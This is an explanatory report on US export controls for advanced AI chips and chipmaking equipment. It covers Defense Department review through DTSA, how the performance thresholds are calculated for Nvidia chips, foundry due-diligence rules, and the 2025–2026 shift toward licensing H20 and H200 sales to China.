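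Applications can stay pending past day 90 because a company has little means of enforcing the limit. The limit comes from the executive order and the regulation, although both BIS and Warren call it statutory. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, contains only Congress's non-binding opinion that BIS should generally decide within 30 days. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, and BIS does not automatically issue a licence when time runs out. For the company, an indefinite wait can be worse than a refusal, which comes with reasons and a right to appeal. In April 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* to speed up decisions.

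### Decisions that Defense cannot appeal

The escalation process applies only to licence applications. Defense has a weaker formal position in decisions about which exports need an application.

When BIS writes rules, ECRA gives Defense a part in approving the criteria for the control list. According to the text on FindLaw, the Secretary of Commerce may set the level of control for emerging and foundational technologies "in coordination with" the Secretary of Defense and others. The same section applies the 1995 order to licence applications for those technologies, but not to the choice of controls. Defense can argue its case inside the administration, but the order gives it no right to force a vote on a rule or to appeal to the Review Board. A separate interagency process governs the Entity List, with a committee deciding on additions.

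Defense has even less say over classification. A company unsure which ECCN covers its product can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days. BIS processed 3,700 of these requests in 2023. The U.S. Code requires Commerce to consult Defense, State and Energy only about items that the departments "mutually determine" are significant enough, and it provides no appeal if they disagree about the classification. Yet a classification can matter more than a licence, because it covers every sale of the product and can remove the need for a licence.

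## What does the Defense Department examine, and how do munitions licences differ?

The Defense Department advises on export licences but cannot issue them, even for missiles, according to a training text from the Pentagon's university for officials who handle arms sales (DSCU, 2024). The department's influence therefore depends heavily on how well its reviewers judge a sale. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) does most of the reviewing.

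### Inside DTSA

Licence cases from State and Commerce enter and leave the Pentagon through one part of DTSA. DTSA's *Export Control Directorate* describes a staff of engineers, scientists and licensing analysts in five divisions. One division covers manned aircraft, another covers sensors and electronics, and a third covers missiles, drones and space.

The Semiconductors, Cyber, Land and Sea Division handles AI chips. According to DTSA's *Export Control Directorate IPT Divisions*, its portfolio covers semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and machine tools, as well as naval mines, ammunition, armour, and chemical, biological and nuclear technology.

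The fifth division handles regulations and relations with other agencies. It reviews draft export rules and represents Defense on the committees that settle disputes over dual-use licences. It also assesses the harm to national security when a company reports its own violation to State, according to DTSA's *Export Control Directorate RIO Division*.

DTSA processed 44,676 munitions and dual-use licences in 2019, more than in earlier years. Its dual-use caseload has probably shrunk since 2023, because BIS has been processing fewer applications. But fewer cases don't necessarily mean less work, since a large sale of AI chips to a new data centre company with unfamiliar owners takes much more work to review than a routine sale of machine parts to an ally.

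DTSA's budget is small by Pentagon standards. It spent $43.8 million in fiscal year 2025 and received $38.3 million for 2026, a cut of about 13 percent, according to the Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026). The administration requested $47.1 million for 2027. BIS had roughly $190 million in 2024, according to GAO, although that also paid for investigators and other work that DTSA does not do.

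For most of its history, DTSA belonged to the policy side of the Pentagon. Its charter (Department of Defense, 2016) placed its director under the Under Secretary for Policy, whose staff work on strategy and relations with other countries. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DTSA's transfer to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose staff buy weapons and look after the defence industry. The department completed the move on 10 February 2026 (DSCA, *Department of War Finalizes Realignment of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency*, 2026). DSCA, which runs arms sales between governments, moved at the same time.

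Hegseth's memorandum, the Department of War's *Unifying the Department's Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise to Improve Efficiency* (2025), gave faster arms sales as the main reason. Foreign governments had more than 16,000 open purchases from the US government, worth $903 billion. If security reviewers work alongside the people who buy weapons, they can raise problems while engineers are still designing a system, when it is cheaper to build a version that is safe to export. This argument is sensible for fighter jets but has little to do with commercial AI chips, which the Pentagon does not design.

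The same memorandum set a goal of increasing total defence sales. In the 1980s DTSA's supporters in Congress wanted it to counter a bias towards trade at Commerce, but it now answers to an official who also has sales goals. Those goals will not necessarily weaken its reviews of chips, because they concern weapons and the Under Secretary for Policy still sets strategic direction. Hegseth also told the two under secretaries to examine where DTSA's work unrelated to arms sales should go. That work appears to include reviews of dual-use licences, so those reviews could move again.

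### What a reviewer looks for

The Defense Department has asked broadly similar questions for decades. A directive from the Department of Defense (1984) required officials to evaluate each transfer case by case, considering the technology, its effect on military operations, the available intelligence and the policy questions. The modern instruction, the Department of Defense's *International Transfers of Technology, Articles, and Services* (2014), covers both dual-use and munitions items.

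Suppose the company from the earlier example applies to sell 4,000 AI chips to an operator in a friendly country. DTSA's engineers first assess what the chips can do and whether the technical details in the application are complete and consistent. They also need to judge what the chips would add to a foreign military's abilities if they were diverted.

Next they ask whether the product suits its stated use, which is often a good way to find a suspicious sale. For example, the operator might say that all 4,000 chips will run in one building with a one-megawatt power supply. At about 700 watts each, the chips alone would need 2.8 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment, so either the operator has made a mistake or many of the chips are going somewhere else.

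Reviewers then look into the buyer and everyone else in the deal. DTSA's *Defense Technology Security Reviews* explains that the office does its own checks on end users and considers the buyer's record and how well the destination country enforces export controls. Even an honest buyer in a country with weak enforcement can present a high risk of diversion, because a dishonest employee or customer could pass the chips on with little fear of being caught.

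Reviewers also search for precedents using USXPORTS, a classified Defense system through which BIS sends applications to the other agencies and receives their recommendations. Precedents save time and help officials treat similar companies alike. They are probably less reliable for AI chips than for technology that changes more slowly, since an approval from three years ago may have concerned a much weaker chip or a buyer with different owners.

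USXPORTS lacks some of the information reviewers need. Defense officials told GAO that it was meant to be the official licensing database for all the agencies, but BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and uses USXPORTS only for referrals. USXPORTS also doesn't include BIS's reports on foreign buyers, so the Energy Department sometimes doesn't know that a report exists.

If the sale looks risky but might still be acceptable, DTSA can recommend conditions, such as limiting who uses the chips or requiring the operator to record where each one is. DTSA can also ask for a technology control plan, which sets out how the parties will train staff, restrict foreign nationals' access, protect data and get approval before releasing information. Such conditions work best when someone can check them. An inspector can count the chips in a building fairly easily, but will find it much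 harder to tell what a customer computed on them six months ago.

### How the military services and intelligence agencies take part

Before making a recommendation, DTSA gathers views from other parts of the Pentagon, which can include the Army, Navy and Air Force, the Joint Staff and the defence agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct their own staff and the regional military commands to emphasise preserving American technological superiority and ensuring that US and allied forces can work together. These aims can conflict. For example, an ally that is refused a secure radio may buy one that is incompatible with American radios.

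The services have the most influence over weapons technology that they own. According to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), when a foreign government buys directly from the US government, the service that owns the technology checks whether an existing policy or precedent allows the sale. One official estimated that more than 70 percent of cases continue earlier sales, such as updates to equipment the buyer already has.

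New or especially sensitive technology goes to specialist reviewers. For example, a fighter aircraft might need separate approvals for its stealth features, night vision equipment and satellite navigation. The National Security Agency leads reviews of secure communications equipment, and a committee that includes the intelligence agencies considers exceptions to the rules on sharing classified military information. If any relevant reviewer says no, the government refuses the request, although officials often try to save the sale by changing the equipment.

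Those specialists have a veto, which DTSA does not have over dual-use licences. No military service developed commercial AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or wrote a policy on which countries may have them, so for these chips Defense probably relies more on DTSA's own engineers and on intelligence about the buyer.

Staff shortages affect the arms sales reviews too. Six of the ten organisations that Defense surveyed had missed review deadlines, and the Navy estimated that it needed 126 more full-time employees. Officials reviewed some transfers to Ukraine within hours in 2022, but only by working overtime and putting other cases aside.

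### How State licenses munitions

A foreign government that wants American weapons can buy them from the US government, as described above, or directly from an American company. In a direct sale, the company needs a munitions licence from the State Department. Hegseth's memorandum put the value of the previous year's approvals at $200 billion.

The company applies to State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The State Department says its officials consider whether the sale would advance US foreign policy, national security and world peace. They screen the parties against a watch list, which had about 295,000 entries in fiscal year 2025, up from about 241,000 the year before. A match can trigger an investigation under Blue Lantern, State's programme for checking foreign buyers. Officials can make these checks before the licence is issued, between the licence and shipment, or after delivery,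 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

State decides some applications itself and refers others to DTSA. DTSA's engineers and analysts ask much the same questions as they would about a dual-use item. They then recommend that State approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with provisos, which is the munitions term for licence conditions. A proviso might allow a company to show a customer how to operate a radar but not how the radar's software identifies targets. State makes the final decision and writes any provisos into the licence.

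For large sales, State must notify Congress before issuing the licence. Congress generally has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. It can block the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Notice still gives members a chance to press the administration for changes.

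| | Dual-use items | Munitions items |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Arms Export Control Act |
| List | Commerce Control List | US Munitions List |
| Deciding agency | Commerce, through BIS | State, through the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls |
| Exports that need a licence | A small share, depending on the item, destination, buyer and use | All, unless an exemption applies |
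| Defense's part | Can review any application and appeal as far as the President | Advises on applications that State refers |
| Policy toward China | Varies from no licence requirement to a policy of denial | Policy of denial |
| Role of Congress | Advance notice of a few sensitive kinds of export | Advance notice of large sales, which it can vote to block |
| Company's appeal | To Commerce, within 45 days of a final refusal | Request to State to reconsider, within 30 days |

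Munitions and dual-use licensing differ largely in when a licence is required. The Arms Export Control Act's regulations require one for every transaction unless a specific exemption applies, as *Technology Transfer / Export Control* notes. Most dual-use exports need no licence, so Defense never sees them.

The State Department has a standing policy of refusing munitions licences for China, and Congress separately suspended them after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, though a president can waive the suspension. DTSA's reviewers therefore have little to debate when a munitions application names a Chinese buyer. They can spend much longer on an application to export a dual-use item to China, because the decision may depend on the exact product and customer.

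Formally, Defense has stronger rights in individual dual-use cases than in munitions cases, because munitions licensing has no series of appeals like the one for dual-use licences. Defense has more power over the Munitions List itself than over individual munitions licences. Under Executive Order 13637, which delegates the President's munitions powers, State needs the Secretary of Defense's agreement to add or remove a category of items.

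### Which system covers a chip?

A company first checks the Munitions List. If its product clearly fits an entry there, State has jurisdiction. If not, the company checks the Commerce Control List. The company normally makes this judgement itself and faces penalties if it is wrong.

A company unsure which system covers its product can ask State for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The company explains what the product does, why engineers developed it and who buys it. State decides after consulting Commerce and Defense, whose response DTSA coordinates. A BIS classification does not settle which system applies, because BIS can only say where a product belongs on the Commerce list if Commerce has jurisdiction.

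These requests have become much less common. BIS reviewed 1,203 of them in 2013 but only 191 in 2023, according to GAO. The Obama administration's reforms probably explain much of the fall, since officials replaced many vague entries on the Munitions List with more specific ones.

Semiconductors can fall under either system. If a company designs a custom chip to process signals for the radar in one type of missile, State licenses it, because the Munitions List covers custom chips whose function is specially designed for a defence article. The entry depends on what the chip is for, so it applies even if the chip is slower than the processor in a cheap laptop.

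Radiation-hardened chips show how the boundary can move. Radiation in space or from a nuclear explosion can change the data in an ordinary chip or destroy its circuits. Chips made with special designs and materials can withstand this, which makes them useful in commercial satellites but also in missiles and nuclear weapons. The Munitions List used to cover chips that passed five tests of radiation resistance. In 2014 officials moved these chips and most commercial satellites to Commerce's control.

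These chips remained restricted after the move, and Commerce has a policy of refusing them to China. For buyers elsewhere, DTSA has often asked for a plan to account for every radiation-hardened part, including damaged and destroyed ones. A small chip is easy to steal or resell, and a buyer could falsely report that it broke during testing.

Commerce controls exports of Nvidia's H200 because Nvidia designed it for general computing and sells it to civilian customers. An army could use it to plan attacks, but under the munitions rules a buyer's intended use does not by itself turn a commercial product into a munitions item. Nvidia would still need to consider Commerce's separate restrictions on military users. If an arms maker installs the same GPU in a missile's guidance system, the complete system is a munitions item, but Nvidia's other GPUs remain dual-use.

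There is also a practical case for leaving commercial AI chips with Commerce. Munitions controls generally still apply to an American part once it is inside a foreign product, however small its share of the product's value. If officials put the H200 on the Munitions List, a server maker in Taiwan or a cloud company in Germany could need State's permission to resell a machine containing one. Foreign customers would have a strong reason to look for other suppliers, as satellite makers did when they began advertising products without American parts. Commerce can set different rules for different chips, countries and buyers, although companies can then design products that fall just below its limits.

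## Which chips and chipmaking tools need a licence, and how is the line drawn?

Most of BIS's limits on AI chips are numerical, and a company can calculate from a chip's datasheet whether it exceeds them. BIS measures how much computing a chip can do and how much it can do per unit of silicon area. A chip above the limits falls under ECCN 3A090. Computers containing one fall under 4A090 or under ".z" paragraphs that BIS added to nine ECCNs in 2023, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by installing the chip in a server.

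These chips need a licence for China and the other countries in group D:5, and for a wider set of countries that raise national security or missile concerns. Since November 2026, they have also needed one for five more countries where officials fear diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the first of these controls to China's military-civil fusion policy in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It described the military danger more fully in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), arguing that large AI models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons, and make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. Developers need enormous processing power to build such models, so BIS restricts the chips that supply it.

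### How to calculate a chip's performance

AI models mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add the results to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can do this in theory:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number, in trillions, of these multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The rate advertised on a datasheet already includes this doubling, so it only has to be multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

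Under the EAR, a company calculating a chip's TPP must count all the processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the company must use the one that gives the highest TPP. It must also use the chip's speed on "dense" data. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip.

For example, Nvidia's datasheet for the H200 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits when the chip skips zeros. The dense figure, without skipping, is half that, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same.

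The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced processors. The H200 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon and a performance density of about 19.4. Without this measure, a company could divide a powerful processor into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and sell them to a buyer who would connect them.

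A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row below.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

3A090.b does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and 3A090.a covers them only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

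Using Nvidia's datasheets and published die sizes, the results for six of its data-centre chips are as follows.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 6.6 | 300 | 3A090.a, on density |
| A30 | 165 | 2,640 | 3.2 | 933 | 3A090.b |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a, on TPP and density |
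| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below every line |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a, on TPP and density |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 22 | About 8,000 | 3A090.a, on TPP and density |

The L4 is a small card with less than half the A100's computing power, but its density alone puts it under the stricter paragraph. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has more computing power than the L4 but falls outside 3A090. Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, the H200's predecessor, and disabled much of the computing capacity. The disabled part still counts towards the area, which lowers the density. If the H20 had the same performance on a piece of silicon half the size, its density would be about 5.8 and it would fall under 3A090.b.

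### Why BIS stopped relying on chip-to-chip bandwidth

The original October 2022 test also used a computing-power threshold of 4,800, but a chip that met it needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs that constantly share results, so a chip with slow connections should have been much less useful for training.

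Nvidia's A100 had a connection speed of exactly 600. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection speed of 400. It did the same with the H100, cutting the speed from 900 to 400 to make the H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

Slower connections between chips lengthen training somewhat, but engineers can reduce the delay by sending less data or by sending it while the chips are still calculating. BIS concluded that chips with slower connections offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test and introduced performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

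The change was also meant to make the rule easier to use. One company had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but it simplified the calculation anyway.

The 2023 rule also applied to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they took delivery. It created a notification procedure for some less powerful data-centre chips and for what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* calls "a small number of high-end gaming chips". One of these gaming chips was Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The new test had removed one way of designing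 around the controls, but companies could still design chips that fell just below the new thresholds.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but the chip also has to fetch the numbers it calculates with. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them, and it often limits how fast a trained AI model can produce output.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and each takes up one byte of memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read roughly all 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48. The H20 is therefore potentially faster at this task, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

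That comparison overstates how well the H20 performs when a company serves many users at once. The chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so computing power matters more. But memory bandwidth also affects training, because developers now improve models partly by having them write huge numbers of long practice answers. A test based only on computing power therefore underrates a chip like the H20.

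BIS first dealt with memory in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list as 3A090.c. The entry covers stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type used with the H100, supplies about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 per square millimetre, which is far over the limit. Chinese chip designers could no longer freely buy stacks for their own processors. The entry does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached.

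In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter saying it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The published thresholds did not change, but two chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) could now face different licence requirements because of their memory bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published licensing policy for China in January 2026. A chip can get case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must count both HBM and ordinary memory, and can leave out memory that the chip reaches over a network only if that traffic is already counted in the chip's connection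 speed.

The H200 is well within both limits, and the B200 is over both. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000, so it only just qualifies. Officials seem to have set the limits to fit products they had already decided to consider. Chips within the limits still need a licence.

### Chipmaking tools

BIS controls chipmaking tools as well as finished chips, because China could otherwise use American equipment to make its own chips. BIS argues that making chips above the 3A090 limits is "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools, so restricting these should also limit China's own supply of chips with military uses.

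The rules target "advanced-node" chips. For processors, these are chips made with non-planar transistors or with a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller. The nanometre figure is now more a label for a generation of technology than a measurement. Flash memory, which stores data permanently, counts if it has 128 or more layers. BIS judges ordinary working memory by the size and density of its storage cells, and tightened that definition in December 2024, partly to cover the memory used in HBM.

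Lithography machines print a chip's circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, using light. The EAR estimates the smallest feature a machine can print with this formula:

Smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet type use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. The formula then gives 36 nanometres, within the control limit of 45. A similar machine without water has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres, outside the limit.

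The controls also depend on how precisely a machine aligns the patterns it prints. A factory can make features finer than its machine can print in one pass by printing several patterns between one another, provided they line up. This lets it make fairly advanced processors without a newer machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Entry 3B001 covers those newer machines, along with deep-ultraviolet machines that align patterns to within 1.5 nanometres. Entry 3B993 covers machines that align them to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres.

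Other tools etch material away or deposit thin films. The January 2025 text of 3B993 covers certain etching tools that can cut holes less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Manufacturers need such holes to build dense memory. The same entry covers some equipment for coating the inside of even deeper holes, and add-ons that raise the hourly output of a controlled lithography machine by more than 1 percent. Without a limit on add-ons, a Chinese factory could make more chips with machines it bought before the rules changed.

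BIS also controls some equipment based on its destination. A company may need a licence to send an otherwise unrestricted item to a Chinese factory that makes advanced-node chips. Factories making older chips are easier to supply. The December 2024 rule included an exception for limited exports to some less advanced plants, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. Many tools can make both older and newer chips, so officials have to know how a factory will use each tool.

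Since October 2022, BIS has also required Americans to get a licence for certain work that helps advanced Chinese chip factories, even if the equipment is entirely foreign. An American engineer employed by a Chinese toolmaker could need one to install a Chinese machine. BIS later excluded most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close allies. The rule targets skills that a buyer cannot easily learn from a manual, much as the Bucy report recommended in 1976. It also affects machines already in China, because chipmaking tools need frequent repairs and adjustment.

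BIS put some of the 2022 restrictions into effect quickly. It later said a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important tools and stockpile parts.

### Chips and tools made outside the United States

Foreign factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so these controls depend on the foreign direct product rule. In 2022 BIS wrote a version of the rule for advanced computing that covers foreign-made chips above the 3A090 limits.

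That version first applied to chips going to China and now applies worldwide. BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 while withdrawing most of the global licensing system that had introduced it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 sent from Taiwan to Germany may not need a US licence, but it stays under US jurisdiction, and reselling it to China later would need a licence.

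Another version of the foreign direct product rule covers items for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS associates with designing nuclear and other advanced weapons. A third, stricter version applies to particular customers. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips to the Entity List and applied this version to them, so foundries abroad need a licence to make their chips.

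In December 2024 BIS added two more rules for chipmaking tools. One covers certain tools bound for China and other embargoed countries, and the other a longer list of tools bound for specified companies on the Entity List. A foreign tool can fall under these rules just because it contains a chip made with US technology. Nearly every modern machine contains one, so the rules could cover almost any toolmaker in the world.

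The Bureau of Industry and Security made exceptions for countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, published in September 2024, had already created a licence exception for such countries.

### What foundries must now assume

A foundry may not know how powerful a customer's finished product will be. Its contract may forbid it to study the design, and the design file may not reveal the chip's performance. A Chinese company could therefore get restricted chips made abroad by ordering through a front company or misdescribing the product.

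In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a customer could order pieces of silicon with 45 billion transistors each and have another company package two together. The result would have 90 billion, more than the H100's 80 billion. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

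- The designer is trustworthy. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Others can count as "authorised" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in an arms-embargoed country and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product is small enough.
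- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

"Small enough" generally means fewer than 30 billion transistors in the whole package. Counting the whole package prevents a customer from avoiding the limit by splitting a large processor into several pieces. For products without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

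The Defense Department takes part in this system through the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that decides which designers and packaging companies to approve. The committee's work seems to have taken longer than planned. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline for authorised designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). Designers that apply in time keep their authorised status for only 180 days while they wait for a decision.

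In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed two of the three routes for designers in certain countries. The change applies to designers located in, or ultimately owned from, the countries that already needed a licence for AI chips, and to those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A foundry can no longer clear their chips by counting transistors. The designer must be approved or authorised, or the foundry needs a licence. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and ordering processors in small pieces from Korean or Taiwanese foundries, according to 이 (2026) in the Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

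Some of the burden will fall on honest companies. A Malaysian start-up designing a modest 12-nanometre networking chip does not qualify as authorised, because Malaysia is not among the partner countries. It would need the committee's approval even if its chip had a small fraction of an H100's transistors. Korean firms, six of which are on the list of approved packaging companies, also reportedly fear losing business.

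### Do fixed limits go out of date?

Critics of numerical limits point out that chips keep improving while the limits stay the same. The limit of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) is just below the TPP of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The B200 has more than seven times the A100's TPP, and a gaming card can now exceed the limit. BIS could end up regulating ordinary office and home equipment, as it nearly did with computers in the 1990s.

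The purpose of the controls determines whether that is a reason to raise the limit. If the aim is to deny a foreign military a certain amount of computing power, it is not, because a chip remains just as useful to that military after a faster one goes on sale. If the aim is to keep China a few years behind, the limit has to rise as American products improve. Raising it also reduces the cost to exporters, but it lets China buy chips that the government recently described as dangerous.

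BIS has tried different ways to deal with the problem. The transistor limits for foundries rise on a timetable. The January 2026 limits for China have no timetable, but the policy covers only products already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That should stop a company from designing another A800 to fit just below the new limits, at least until officials extend the policy to newer products.

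TPP can also become a less accurate measure. It counts one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations. As engineers learn to run models well with shorter numbers, a chip built for 4-bit work can do up to four times as many useful operations as a 16-bit chip with the same TPP. BIS could therefore keep the limit at 4,800 and still allow chips that run AI models much faster than those it allowed in 2023.

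## Why did the US go from refusing AI chips to China to licensing some of them?

Exporters need a licence to sell China chips above a certain performance level, and whether they get one depends on policy. From October 2022, the US government tried to keep China's AI developers short of computing power, and BIS reviewed most applications to sell them advanced AI chips under a presumption of denial. In 2025 the Trump administration began trying instead to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips while withholding the best ones. Trade talks with Beijing and lobbying by Nvidia also pushed the government towards granting licences, and it is hard to tell how much each of the three factors mattered.

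### The H20 decision and its reversal

The administration first tightened the controls by requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. Officials cited a risk that buyers would use the chip in a supercomputer.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Biden administration officials, by contrast, had said they would not negotiate over security controls. Lutnick also told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

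In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two similar chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, to China. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", although its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's.

Few sales followed. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

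### The H200 announcement

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October. Trump had raised the possibility of selling China a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, but chose the older H200, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25 percent.

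In eight months, the government went from restricting the H20 to offering licences for the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

The 25 percent is in practice a tariff, though the trade publication MeriTalk describes it as a share of profit and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) calls it a cut of sales. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and the importer pays 25 percent when they enter the United States on their way to China. Trump signed the proclamation imposing the tariff on 14 January 2026. The form of the payment matters because ECRA bans fees for export licences.

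### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS published its new policy the next day. An application gets case-by-case review only if it meets these conditions:

- **Performance.** The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- **Route.** The exporter sends the chip from the United States to a user in China or Macau.
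- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory checks every shipment in the United States before export.
- **Supply.** The sale does not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** China and Macau receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have received.
- **Customers.** The exporter confirms that no military or otherwise prohibited user will get the chips or use them remotely, and describes how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its building.

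Sending the chips through the United States lets the laboratory test them and the government collect the tariff. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

The laboratory, which must have no financial interest in the sale, checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It can test a sample from each batch. This testing should stop an exporter from passing off a Blackwell chip as an H200, but it doesn't show who will use the chips.

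The supply condition is harder to judge. In December 2025 Nvidia was considering making more H200s because Chinese orders exceeded its capacity, according to The Standard. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell for Nvidia with closely related processes, so extra H200s could easily take capacity from Blackwell. Nvidia therefore has to show what TSMC would have made for it without the Chinese orders, which outsiders can't easily check.

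The Bureau of Industry and Security measures the volume limit in total computing power, counting from when the product first went on sale. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China. The limit applies separately to each model, so it does not cap the computing power China can buy across all models. A model's limit stops growing once American customers stop buying it.

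Much of the customer screening depends on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to pass on models trained with the chips to anyone not named in the licence. BIS promises to check the information routinely, but it rarely checks foreign buyers before it issues a licence.

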